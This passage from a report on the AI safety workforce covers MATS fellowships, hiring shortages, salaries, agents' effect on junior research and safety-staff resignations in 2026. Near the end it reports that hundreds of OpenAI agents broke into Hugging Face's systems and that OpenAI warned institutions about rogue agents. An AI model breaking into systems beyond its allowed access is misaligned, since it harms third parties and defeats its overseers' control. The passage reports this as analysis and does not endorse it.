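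The analysis also compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts, candidates who did well on the standard coding test were more likely to be admitted, but they then received no better ratings than other fellows. All the information in the applications combined explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures cover only people whom MATS admitted, and a test can be useful for rejecting weak candidates even if it does little to distinguish among strong ones.

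Even so, the results give reason to doubt the early institute's confidence that it could recognise the few people worth accepting. MATS has much more evidence about each candidate than Yudkowsky got from conversations and emails, and it still can't predict very well which fellows will impress their mentors. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes a case that fits this, in which an applicant rejected earlier by two other fellowships was turned down by eight of nine MATS streams before receiving an offer.

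Formal qualifications matter less than research experience. Kidd said in the interview that the median fellow was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% already had a doctorate. He also said that people who arrived with research experience did much better on average. A complete beginner may therefore need another programme first.

### The twelve weeks

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and the rest in London. How they get a project depends on the mentor. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start and fellows try some for about a week. Each fellow then joins one project, and its mentor makes the main decisions. Other mentors set the direction themselves or help fellows choose from a short list. Adrian Tymes, by contrast, was left waiting for notes from Yudkowsky.

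According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and messages in between. What mentors offer varies, and one biosecurity expert plans two half-hour meetings a week to discuss strategy but warns fellows not to expect help debugging code. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, help when a project stalls and track deadlines. Novamente's recruits had trouble fitting into a close-knit team, and MATS has staff whose job includes making that easier.

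Fellows usually write a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. One alumnus complained that the plan and a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. But these tasks leave a record of what each fellow can do, which MATS uses to decide who may stay longer.

Fellows share an office, meals and housing. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 82% of respondents said that their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Some 63% had met a research collaborator there. One alumnus had learned that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome". In the early 2000s most newcomers knew the Singularity groups only through email, so they had few chances to find a collaborator or hear informally what others were working on.

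For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and pays for housing, meals and travel. The stipend totals $19,200 over three months, not far below the $24,000 that Yudkowsky received for a whole year in 2002, without adjusting for inflation. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, such as rented processors or access to AI models, but they have to justify the spending. Kidd said in January that most fellows had used far less than the $12,000 then available for the whole programme.

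A stipend may be a bonus for a student with no dependants but a necessity for a programmer with a family. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in the winter of 2023–24 because alumni had said they would have come for less. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have come for nothing, but the survey did not include people who could not afford to attend.

### The extension

Because three months is a short time to learn a subject and finish a piece of research, fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, now on $7,680 a month. According to MATS (2026), the decision depends on the mentor's support and on blind reviews of the fellow's earlier work. More than 80% of fellows who apply succeed, and about 75% of all fellows continue.

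The extension accounts for more of the training than the initial programme. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six months, the average fellow spends 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 months in the extension, which is

4.5 ÷ (3 + 4.5) = 60%

of the average time at MATS. After the extension that ran from April to July 2024, MATS found that 75% of scholars had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code as well as papers.

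Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 cohorts. The stipend has since risen from $5,000 a month in the autumn of 2026, so the cost probably has too.

### Programmes for other needs

ARENA, which runs for about a month in London, teaches programmers the engineering they need for safety research. Participants build and train neural networks and repeat standard experiments in interpretability and model testing. Each cohort has about 30 people, who work through set exercises before attempting original research. One MATS alumnus thought they would have gained more from attending MATS a year later, because by then they had learned machine learning at ARENA.

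SPAR lets people try research before leaving a job or degree. It is part-time and remote and pays no stipend, so it can take about 300 people at once, more than twice as many as MATS. Ben Goertzel had found in 2002 that a volunteer with five hours a week could do little for Novamente, but a SPAR mentor can plan a small project around participants' available hours. Many participants will probably produce less than a full-time MATS fellow, but they risk less if research doesn't suit them.

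The Anthropic Fellows Program is aimed more at engineers and researchers who already have careers and want to move into safety. Fellows spend four months on an experimental project chosen from ideas that Anthropic's researchers present. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a copy of the company's announcement, reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. The fellowship therefore also lets Anthropic try out possible employees.

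About a fifth of the alumni of the main late-stage fellowships have done at least one other, and people also move to MATS from SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. Each programme can count the same person as a success, so adding up their figures would overstate how many researchers they have trained in total.

### Where the alumni go

By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni. It reported that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, at nonprofits, AI companies and elsewhere. A year earlier, 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were working in safety. The fall may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for jobs. MATS also reported that 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active.

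Some people counted as "working in AI safety" have insecure positions. Kidd said that the 80% included independent researchers who lived on grants. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship, and 29% were researching independently. One alumnus had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to rely on again.

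That survey also had a low response rate. Its 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni, and 56 of the respondents worked on alignment. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 ÷ 157), if none of the other 85 alumni did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer questions about it.

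In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, which received 123 replies, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills. This was the most common answer, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Hal Finney had told Yudkowsky in 2002 that a degree would make him more credible to funders. A fellowship can now provide some of that credibility within a few months, through a published result and a recommendation from a researcher employers know. It also saves employers some of the work of finding good candidates.

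### How many researchers a programme adds

None of these figures shows how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme. Suppose that 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them go into AI safety. If 50 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the programme added

80 − 50 = 30

researchers. At Kidd's $40,800 per fellow, the cohort costs $4.08 million. That is $51,000 for each alumnus in the field, but $136,000 for each researcher the programme added. The next table keeps the 80 successes and changes only the number who would have entered anyway.

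| Would have entered anyway | Added by the programme | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $68,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $136,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $408,000 |

A programme with an excellent placement rate could therefore be very good or quite poor value. It may also help the 50 who would have entered anyway. If each of them starts six months earlier, the field gains 25 years of research. The 30 additional researchers would add 150 years if each stays for five. Faster entry is one of MATS's main aims.

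There is reason to think that many MATS fellows would have entered AI safety research without the programme. Most had shown strong research ability before MATS accepted them, and those willing to work unpaid were clearly determined. But able people can also find well-paid jobs in ordinary software, and some fellows might have taken one if no fellowship had offered them a mentor and a place to start.

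In the 2024 survey, 78% of responding alumni said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. About 10% thought that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. These answers don't settle how much difference MATS made, because "possibly" is vague and people find it hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

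Comparing fellows with similar people who did not take part would give a better estimate. None of the programmes described here appears to have published such a comparison, although each has records of the applicants it turned down. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a better comparison group than all rejected applicants, who were weaker on average to begin with. This is especially true because selection is so uncertain that the last person accepted and the first person rejected may be equally good. Economists use a method called regression discontinuity design to estimate a programme's effect by comparing people who scored just above and just below the cutoff.

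MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Imagine that 18 months later it looked up 60 of them who never got a place, along with the 60 lowest-ranked fellows, and found that 80% of the fellows were working in AI safety but only 60% of the others. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.16,

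or 16 points either way. The programme might have added anything from 4 to 36 researchers per 100 fellows. Combining six such cohorts would narrow the margin to between 6 and 7 points. For programmes that take 15 or 30 people at a time, pooling their results would be almost unavoidable.

Such a study would measure the effect on people near the cutoff, but a few exceptional fellows may do much of a cohort's most important work. The effect on those fellows could be larger, because their work may matter more, or smaller, because they might have been the most likely to succeed without help. Some people on the waiting list would join another fellowship, so the study would partly compare one programme with another.

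Choosing at random among the strongest applicants would give clearer evidence, but MATS's mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows and might not accept a lottery. Looking up past applicants would not change anyone's chances of getting in. The main concern would be their privacy, since they gave their details for a different purpose.

Even a good comparison of applicants would not measure the effect on everyone else. If a fellow takes a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the fellow has gained a career without adding to the number of researchers in the field. If that were true of 20 of the 30 added researchers in the example, the field would have grown by only ten.

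Alumni who start organisations are different, because they create posts for other people. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The founders of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

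## Mentors, senior staff and jobs

Fellows who finish a training programme still need a job, and most also need an experienced researcher to supervise them. In 2002 the Singularity Institute had one researcher and no money for a second. By the mid-2020s AI safety organisations had far more money and many willing beginners, but too few people who could lead research or manage researchers.

### What employers wanted in 2024

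In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each to check the common claim that AI safety's main shortage was of research leaders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) called the claim partly right. The shortage mostly affected mid-sized organisations, and even these often needed people skills more than new research ideas.

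MATS sorted researchers into three types, though few people fit only one. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, link theory with experiments and start new lines of research. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, are strong experimenters who run many tests and quickly use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing people and projects or by explaining the work.

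| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Too few people to manage staff and projects |
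| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for established lines of research |

University laboratories also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Hardly anyone else wanted another connector without a strong record. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. But many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become connectors. Yudkowsky had looked for people who could lay the foundations of a new subject, whereas most employers in 2024 wanted people to test ideas they already had.

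Many interviewees said they would like about 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. One of the study's authors estimates that a manager makes room for five to ten additional researchers. An organisation that lacks two managers may therefore be unable to hire 10 to 20 researchers, even if it has found good candidates and can pay them.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for AI companies, because the team considered a manager its most important hire. The job was hard to fill because it called for experience in research or engineering, skill at managing people, and enthusiasm for the team's research. The author replied that a team can want a manager most and still need more iterators than managers.

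Another reader thought that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness in the method, because an organisation built around one person's ideas has little use for a second such person, even though the field may need that person to found another organisation. MATS deliberately said little about who should found new organisations.

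### The shortage of supervisors

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that technical organisations often couldn't take on more junior researchers even when they had the money, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Growing too quickly would have overloaded their existing staff.

According to MATS, these organisations became "hyper-selective" and looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start. Employers put most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, and less in degrees, interviews and even publications. This favours people who have already worked with someone in the field, and a fellowship is one of the few ways for a newcomer to do so. Some larger organisations could have supervised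 more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

Rapid growth explains part of the shortage. If the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, as McAleese estimated, at least half of those working in 2025 had been in the field for three years or less. Faster growth would make the problem worse. BlueDot Impact wants the field to become 50 times larger in about five years. At a steady rate of growth, the share of people with at least three years' experience would then be at most

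50^(−3/5) ≈ 0.10,

or about a tenth. Experienced people could come from other fields, but they would need time to learn this one.

The interviewees' advice to training programmes came down to six recommendations:

1. Observe candidates for longer in realistic work. A three-month project is often too short to tell who is independent and who works well only under close supervision.
2. Offer four-week work trials purely for hiring. These would produce less research but let employers assess four to five times as many people.
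3. Have mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence.
4. Give fellows practice in large shared codebases, where they have to coordinate with other engineers.
5. Place people interested in governance inside real policy work, for example in congressional offices or government agencies.
6. Teach fellows more about the field as a whole, including forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different research plans.

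The first two recommendations work against each other, and MATS calls the shorter trials paradoxical. Most of the recommendations would help employers choose among candidates or help candidates prepare for work. They would do less to increase the number of supervisors, and longer trials would take more of current supervisors' time. Over several years, though, fellows who learn to work independently could become supervisors themselves.

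Both studies relied on interviews that readers can't check. MATS promised its 2024 interviewees anonymity and reported their views as a consensus, without naming people or organisations. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It also runs a fellowship that employers use to find staff, so it had an interest in hearing that fellowships are valuable. Teichman called his study a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative one, and noted that he had spoken to fewer people in governance.

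Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid about their hiring problems, but they still weren't neutral. An employer may call applicants unready when the real problem is that the post pays too little or nobody wants to spend time training them. People who tried to enter the field and gave up might have described the same problem differently, but neither study was designed to interview them.

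Employers' forecasts are even weaker evidence. In 2024 the interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs. In the later study, most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said he hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but the companies now wanted iterators with exceptional judgement, or people who were partly connectors.

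### Thousands of fellows for hundreds of posts

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written in spring 2026, Weronika Zurek reviewed what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly the previous three years. Zurek reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. The acceptance rate came from Zurek's own research, then unpublished. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and asked more experienced people to comment on the review.

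A low acceptance rate can exaggerate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because one person may apply to many programmes. Suppose someone applies to ten, with a 3% chance at each. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about a quarter. In practice, programmes look for similar strengths, so a weak candidate's chance is lower and a strong candidate's is higher. MATS, the largest fellowship, made offers to about 5.5% of its applicants for summer 2026.

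Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Funding more places would not help much if programmes can't find enough applicants who meet their standard. But Zurek argued that staff with thousands of applications have little time for each one and probably reject promising people more or less at random. Programmes could tell applicants who narrowly missed a place that they had met the standard, or send them straight to the interview stage of another fellowship.

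The number of fellows also looks very high beside the number of jobs. If the field's roughly 600 technical posts grew by a quarter in a year, that would create

600 × 0.25 = 150

new posts. With 2,000 fellows finishing, there would be

2,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 13

fellows for each post, and with 2,500 there would be nearly 17.

This overstates the gap for several reasons. McAleese's count of 600 probably misses many posts, especially at AI companies and universities, and people who leave their jobs create vacancies too. Some fellows want to work on policy, and others will return to a degree. The total may also count people twice if they complete two fellowships in the same year. The second column of the table allows generously for all this by doubling the number of posts, counting a tenth of them as falling vacant each year, and subtracting 500 fellows who want other work and a fifth of the rest as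 duplicates.

| | Simple estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing technical posts | 600 | 1,200 |
| New posts from growth of 25% | 150 | 300 |
| Vacancies from people leaving | Not counted | 120 |
| Fellows who want a technical post | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Fellows for each post | 13 | 3 |

Even if there were only three fellows for each post, most fellows would not get one. They would also be competing with fellows from earlier years and with experienced people who never did a fellowship.

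MATS's placement rate of 80% looks much better than this, but Zurek suspected that MATS did better than most programmes because it was prestigious. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found such work in 2026, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year. McAleese had estimated its size the year before at about 1,100, including policy staff. None of the available counts shows the field ever growing that fast, so probably either most programmes place a smaller share or many of their fellows find work that the counts don't include.

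### Researchers and everyone else

Some people in the field think it trains too many researchers. They argue that organisations have more trouble finding operations staff, policy specialists, managers and people to run training programmes than researchers, but that most fellowships select for research ability. A good organiser with no research record may therefore have no way into the field, while a researcher who completes a fellowship gains contacts and proof of commitment that also help with getting other jobs.

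Zurek found support for this in several kinds of work. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard. For senior operations posts, employers tend to find either committed juniors or experienced managers who know little about AI safety. Leaving such a post empty can hold an organisation back considerably, because a capable head of operations may let it hire several more researchers.

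Another small group, between 30 and 60 people worldwide, decides on AI safety grants and distributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some say they miss promising projects because they lack time. But one grantmaker told Zurek that the field might lose more than it gained by moving a senior safety specialist into the job, so funders often hire committed young people and let them learn.

Policy work needs knowledge that a technical course doesn't teach. Teichman's interviewees had met technically strong candidates who did not know which government agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Zurek identified 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that they train several hundred people a year. Policy organisations have published very little about their hiring, so their needs are less clear.

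The usual argument for favouring researchers is that a technical person can learn to manage people while working, but a manager can't easily pick up years of mathematics and machine learning. This makes sense for someone who decides which experiments a team should run, but not for a finance director. Zurek pointed out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that a talented researcher who takes over an organisation may be a poor leader.

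MATS's 2024 study gave a different reason not to train more amplifiers. Management skills are common outside AI safety, and organisations often succeeded in hiring people who had them but knew little about the field, but too few such people were arriving to meet demand. About 18 months later Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the study, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

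Zurek had also written that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because few have "field-building" in their job title and no single community unites them. Another reader still found the claim astounding, arguing that the environmental, labour and social justice movements had employed organisers for decades and that the Sierra Club alone had chapters in every US state. This reader suggested that the field might be looking in the wrong places.

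Training clearly favours research over other work. It is less certain that the field is shorter of other staff than of senior researchers, because much of the evidence is anecdotes from people trying to fill a particular post. Zurek, for example, found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. In both research and operations, employers had plenty of inexperienced applicants and wanted people with both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety. Another introductory course for either group would do little to supply such people.

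### What AI agents change

AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, now do some of the work that junior researchers used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use them. In October, agents given tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed an estimated 46% of them without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

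OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for watching training runs for problems, but at 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. It warned that part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Someone who gives that answer expects six people with agents to do at least as much as ten without them, which means that agents raise each person's output by a factor of at least

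10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7.

The question was hypothetical, but spending on agents supports the same conclusion. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. A MATS stipend of $6,400 a month is about $300 per working day, so the same money would cover eight fellows' stipends. An employer willing to spend that much on agents presumably values them above extra junior staff, although list prices overstate what OpenAI itself pays.

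Agents could make judgement scarcer. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and running experiments, and 10 hours choosing questions and checking results. If agents cut the 30 hours to 10, the same research takes 20 hours, and choosing and checking take up half of that time instead of a quarter. Even if agents did all the coding and experiments, the researcher could do at most four times as much research, because the research that used to fill a week would still need 10 hours of judgement.

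OpenAI's experience was similar in the summer of 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which it published that September, says that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The company expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and to limit progress.

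Teichman's interviewees expected this to hurt beginners. They said senior engineers noticed and corrected an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced "spaghetti code" that somebody had to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement, strategic sense and skill at directing AI systems.

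Independent evidence supports only part of this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Less experienced researchers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced researchers trusted themselves more. But both groups checked the code in similar ways, usually by running it and rarely with automated tests or a colleague's review. Experienced researchers may still notice more when they check, but the survey did not measure this.

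It is also uncertain how long people will keep their advantage in choosing ideas. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, but they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reported how 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Existing automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them about as closely as human peer reviewers agree with each other. Research taste may therefore be easier to automate than Teichman's interviewees assumed.

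Research can become cheaper without reducing the number of jobs. MATS found a large backlog of experiments in 2024, and employers may want to run many more if each one costs less. OpenAI's safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because the company hired people and moved others into safety while its use of agents was rising. It may still need different kinds of people from those it would have hired in 2024.

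Over the next few years, the scarcest people will probably be those who can choose a worthwhile question, notice when a plausible result is wrong, and supervise both colleagues and research agents. Policy organisations will also need people whom officials trust, and agents cannot easily replace them.

These skills usually come from practice. MATS found in 2024 that iterators develop judgement by running many experiments and discussing the results with others. If employers give routine experiments to AI agents, beginners could lose the work that used to prepare them for senior posts. But a beginner with agents can try far more ideas than a student could a few years ago. Beginners will still need somebody experienced to tell them which of their results to believe, and senior researchers have little time for that.

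## Company laboratories as employers of safety researchers

AI companies want the same experienced researchers as nonprofits and universities do, and can pay them several times as much. How much of the field they employ depends on the count. By McAleese's count, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about a tenth of it in 2025. Olson's higher estimate would make their share

373 ÷ 1,370 ≈ 27%.

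On Olson's figures, OpenAI would also be the field's largest single employer.

### From SL4 to DeepMind

Some of these companies have roots in the early Singularity groups. Shane Legg worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind around 2000, posted to SL4, and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who was looking for a book title. He then did a doctorate in Switzerland on defining and measuring machine intelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman.

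Some of DeepMind's early money came through donors to the Singularity Institute. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, the institute's largest donor. Thiel's investment fund became one of DeepMind's first backers, as did Jaan Tallinn, another donor, who later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his remark about DeepMind fits the other evidence.

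At DeepMind, Legg could combine safety and AGI research, in line with his 2008 argument against working on safety alone. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly so that Google would not control AGI alone. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful. Each new company hired safety researchers but also increased the competition to develop AI.

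### What the companies pay

In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability research posts at $315,000 to $560,000 a year. That December OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would oversee its work on dangerous abilities in its models. An informal estimate from about the same time put offers to mid-level engineers and researchers across Anthropic at roughly $550,000. Safety researchers therefore seem to earn about as much as most colleagues who work on capabilities. The highest offers, however, have gone to people who build models. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

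Other employers pay much less. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $85,000 to $190,000). A doctoral student in computer science at a leading American university typically lives on $40,000 to $55,000, and most new assistant professors earn less than $200,000. A MATS fellow's stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, about a quarter of the lowest salary in Anthropic's 2025 range. A few nonprofits can match company salaries for one or two people, as MIRI did for Yudkowsky in 2024.

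Shares can widen the gap further. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The company went public in November. Shares also create a conflict of interest for safety staff. An employee who holds $2 million in shares and persuades the company to delay a product loses $100,000 if the delay lowers the share price by 5%. Some employees plan to give much of this money away, possibly to AI safety, so the overall effect on the field is hard to judge.

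A reputation for safety also helps a company recruit. Fortune reported in May 2024 that AI specialists who worried about the technology did not want to waste time at a company that ignored the risks, and that Anthropic had benefited most from this. Engineers who build AI might also choose an employer partly for its safety reputation, out of fear that people would blame them for a harmful system. If so, a respected safety team helps a company hire capabilities researchers too.

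### Moves between safety and capabilities

More than 40% of Anthropic's first fellows stayed on full-time. This is the best figure for how many trainees join a company, because MATS's placement rate also counts jobs at nonprofits and other employers.

No company appears to publish how many people move from safety to capabilities work, and outsiders can't work it out from job titles. Many of the moves people have described are between employers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the safety of superintelligence, left for Anthropic in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026 OpenAI moved some staff from other work into safety.

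A researcher can also speed up AI without changing jobs. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, published a way to train an AI on a goal that nobody can write as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from these choices to predict what people prefer, and the AI trains to score well on the program's predictions. The researchers used about 900 choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

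They meant this as safety research, because it gave people a way to tell a machine what they wanted. OpenAI then used it on language models. In 2022 the people who rated its models' answers preferred those of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way, where parameters are the numbers a model learns, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For these raters, the method made up for a model

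175 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 135

times smaller. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. It made language models more useful and less likely to insult people or help them commit crimes, and it also helped to start the commercial race that safety researchers now complain about. Somebody would probably have found a similar method within a few years, so it is unclear how much sooner the race began because of it.

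Anyone counting moves between safety and capabilities would have to decide whether such work is safety or capabilities research. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS described a strategy with the same problem. He said the field's main plan, measured by money and people, is to build an AI just capable enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. Leike called such a system an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". Critics reply that an AI strong enough to help would already be dangerous. Even if they are wrong, an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable.

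### Reasons to work where the models are

Kidd's account also gives one of the better reasons to join a company. If AI systems will do most of the alignment research, the first people able to direct it will be those with access to the strongest models, which companies use internally before anyone outside sees them.

Safety staff can also test a method on the models that may be dangerous, rather than on older or smaller ones, and can warn colleagues before a release. The company can then share what its staff learn with rivals or the government. If Anthropic stopped, others would carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who questioned the Singularity Institute's staff in 2011 and now works at Anthropic, argues that too many people in AI do not believe in the risks. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire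 people who want to be at the frontier.

Safety researchers at a company may not get the access they are promised. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned the following May, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Other colleagues also left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimated that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety early in 2024 and about 16 by August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

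Influence also depends on whether employees can disagree. In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The reasons for leaving varied, so the departures are poor evidence of how any one company treats its safety staff.

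### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic that September drew much attention, worked on capabilities rather than safety. In his statement, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he says he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His departure therefore took a little effort away from capabilities research and none from safety. According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were trying to be first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

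In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, written about ten days after he left, Joe Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, which assesses AI systems from outside. He describes former colleagues who felt trapped, fearing that they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on and that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress to its current pace could be a win, but he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He also points out that companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits.

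Researchers can also leave a company without leaving the field, as Benton did by joining METR. METR needs people who know how companies train and test their models, and former employees do. But it can see only what companies show it, so it also depends on current employees who are willing to cooperate.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company in October after three and a half years. He told NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the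 systems become more capable.

Robinson's main example was an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI laboratories to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several independent safeguards, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He also called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents and thought new laws alone would not be enough.

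OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it could cite recent decisions as evidence. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had cancelled its latest model after tests found safety problems, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These steps were costly, and tests by OpenAI's own staff led to at least one of them. But they came after the break-in, and Robinson had complained that safety measures were following incidents in this way.

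According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Without knowing what the three did, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting secrets or silencing critics.

### Bengio's appeal and those who stayed

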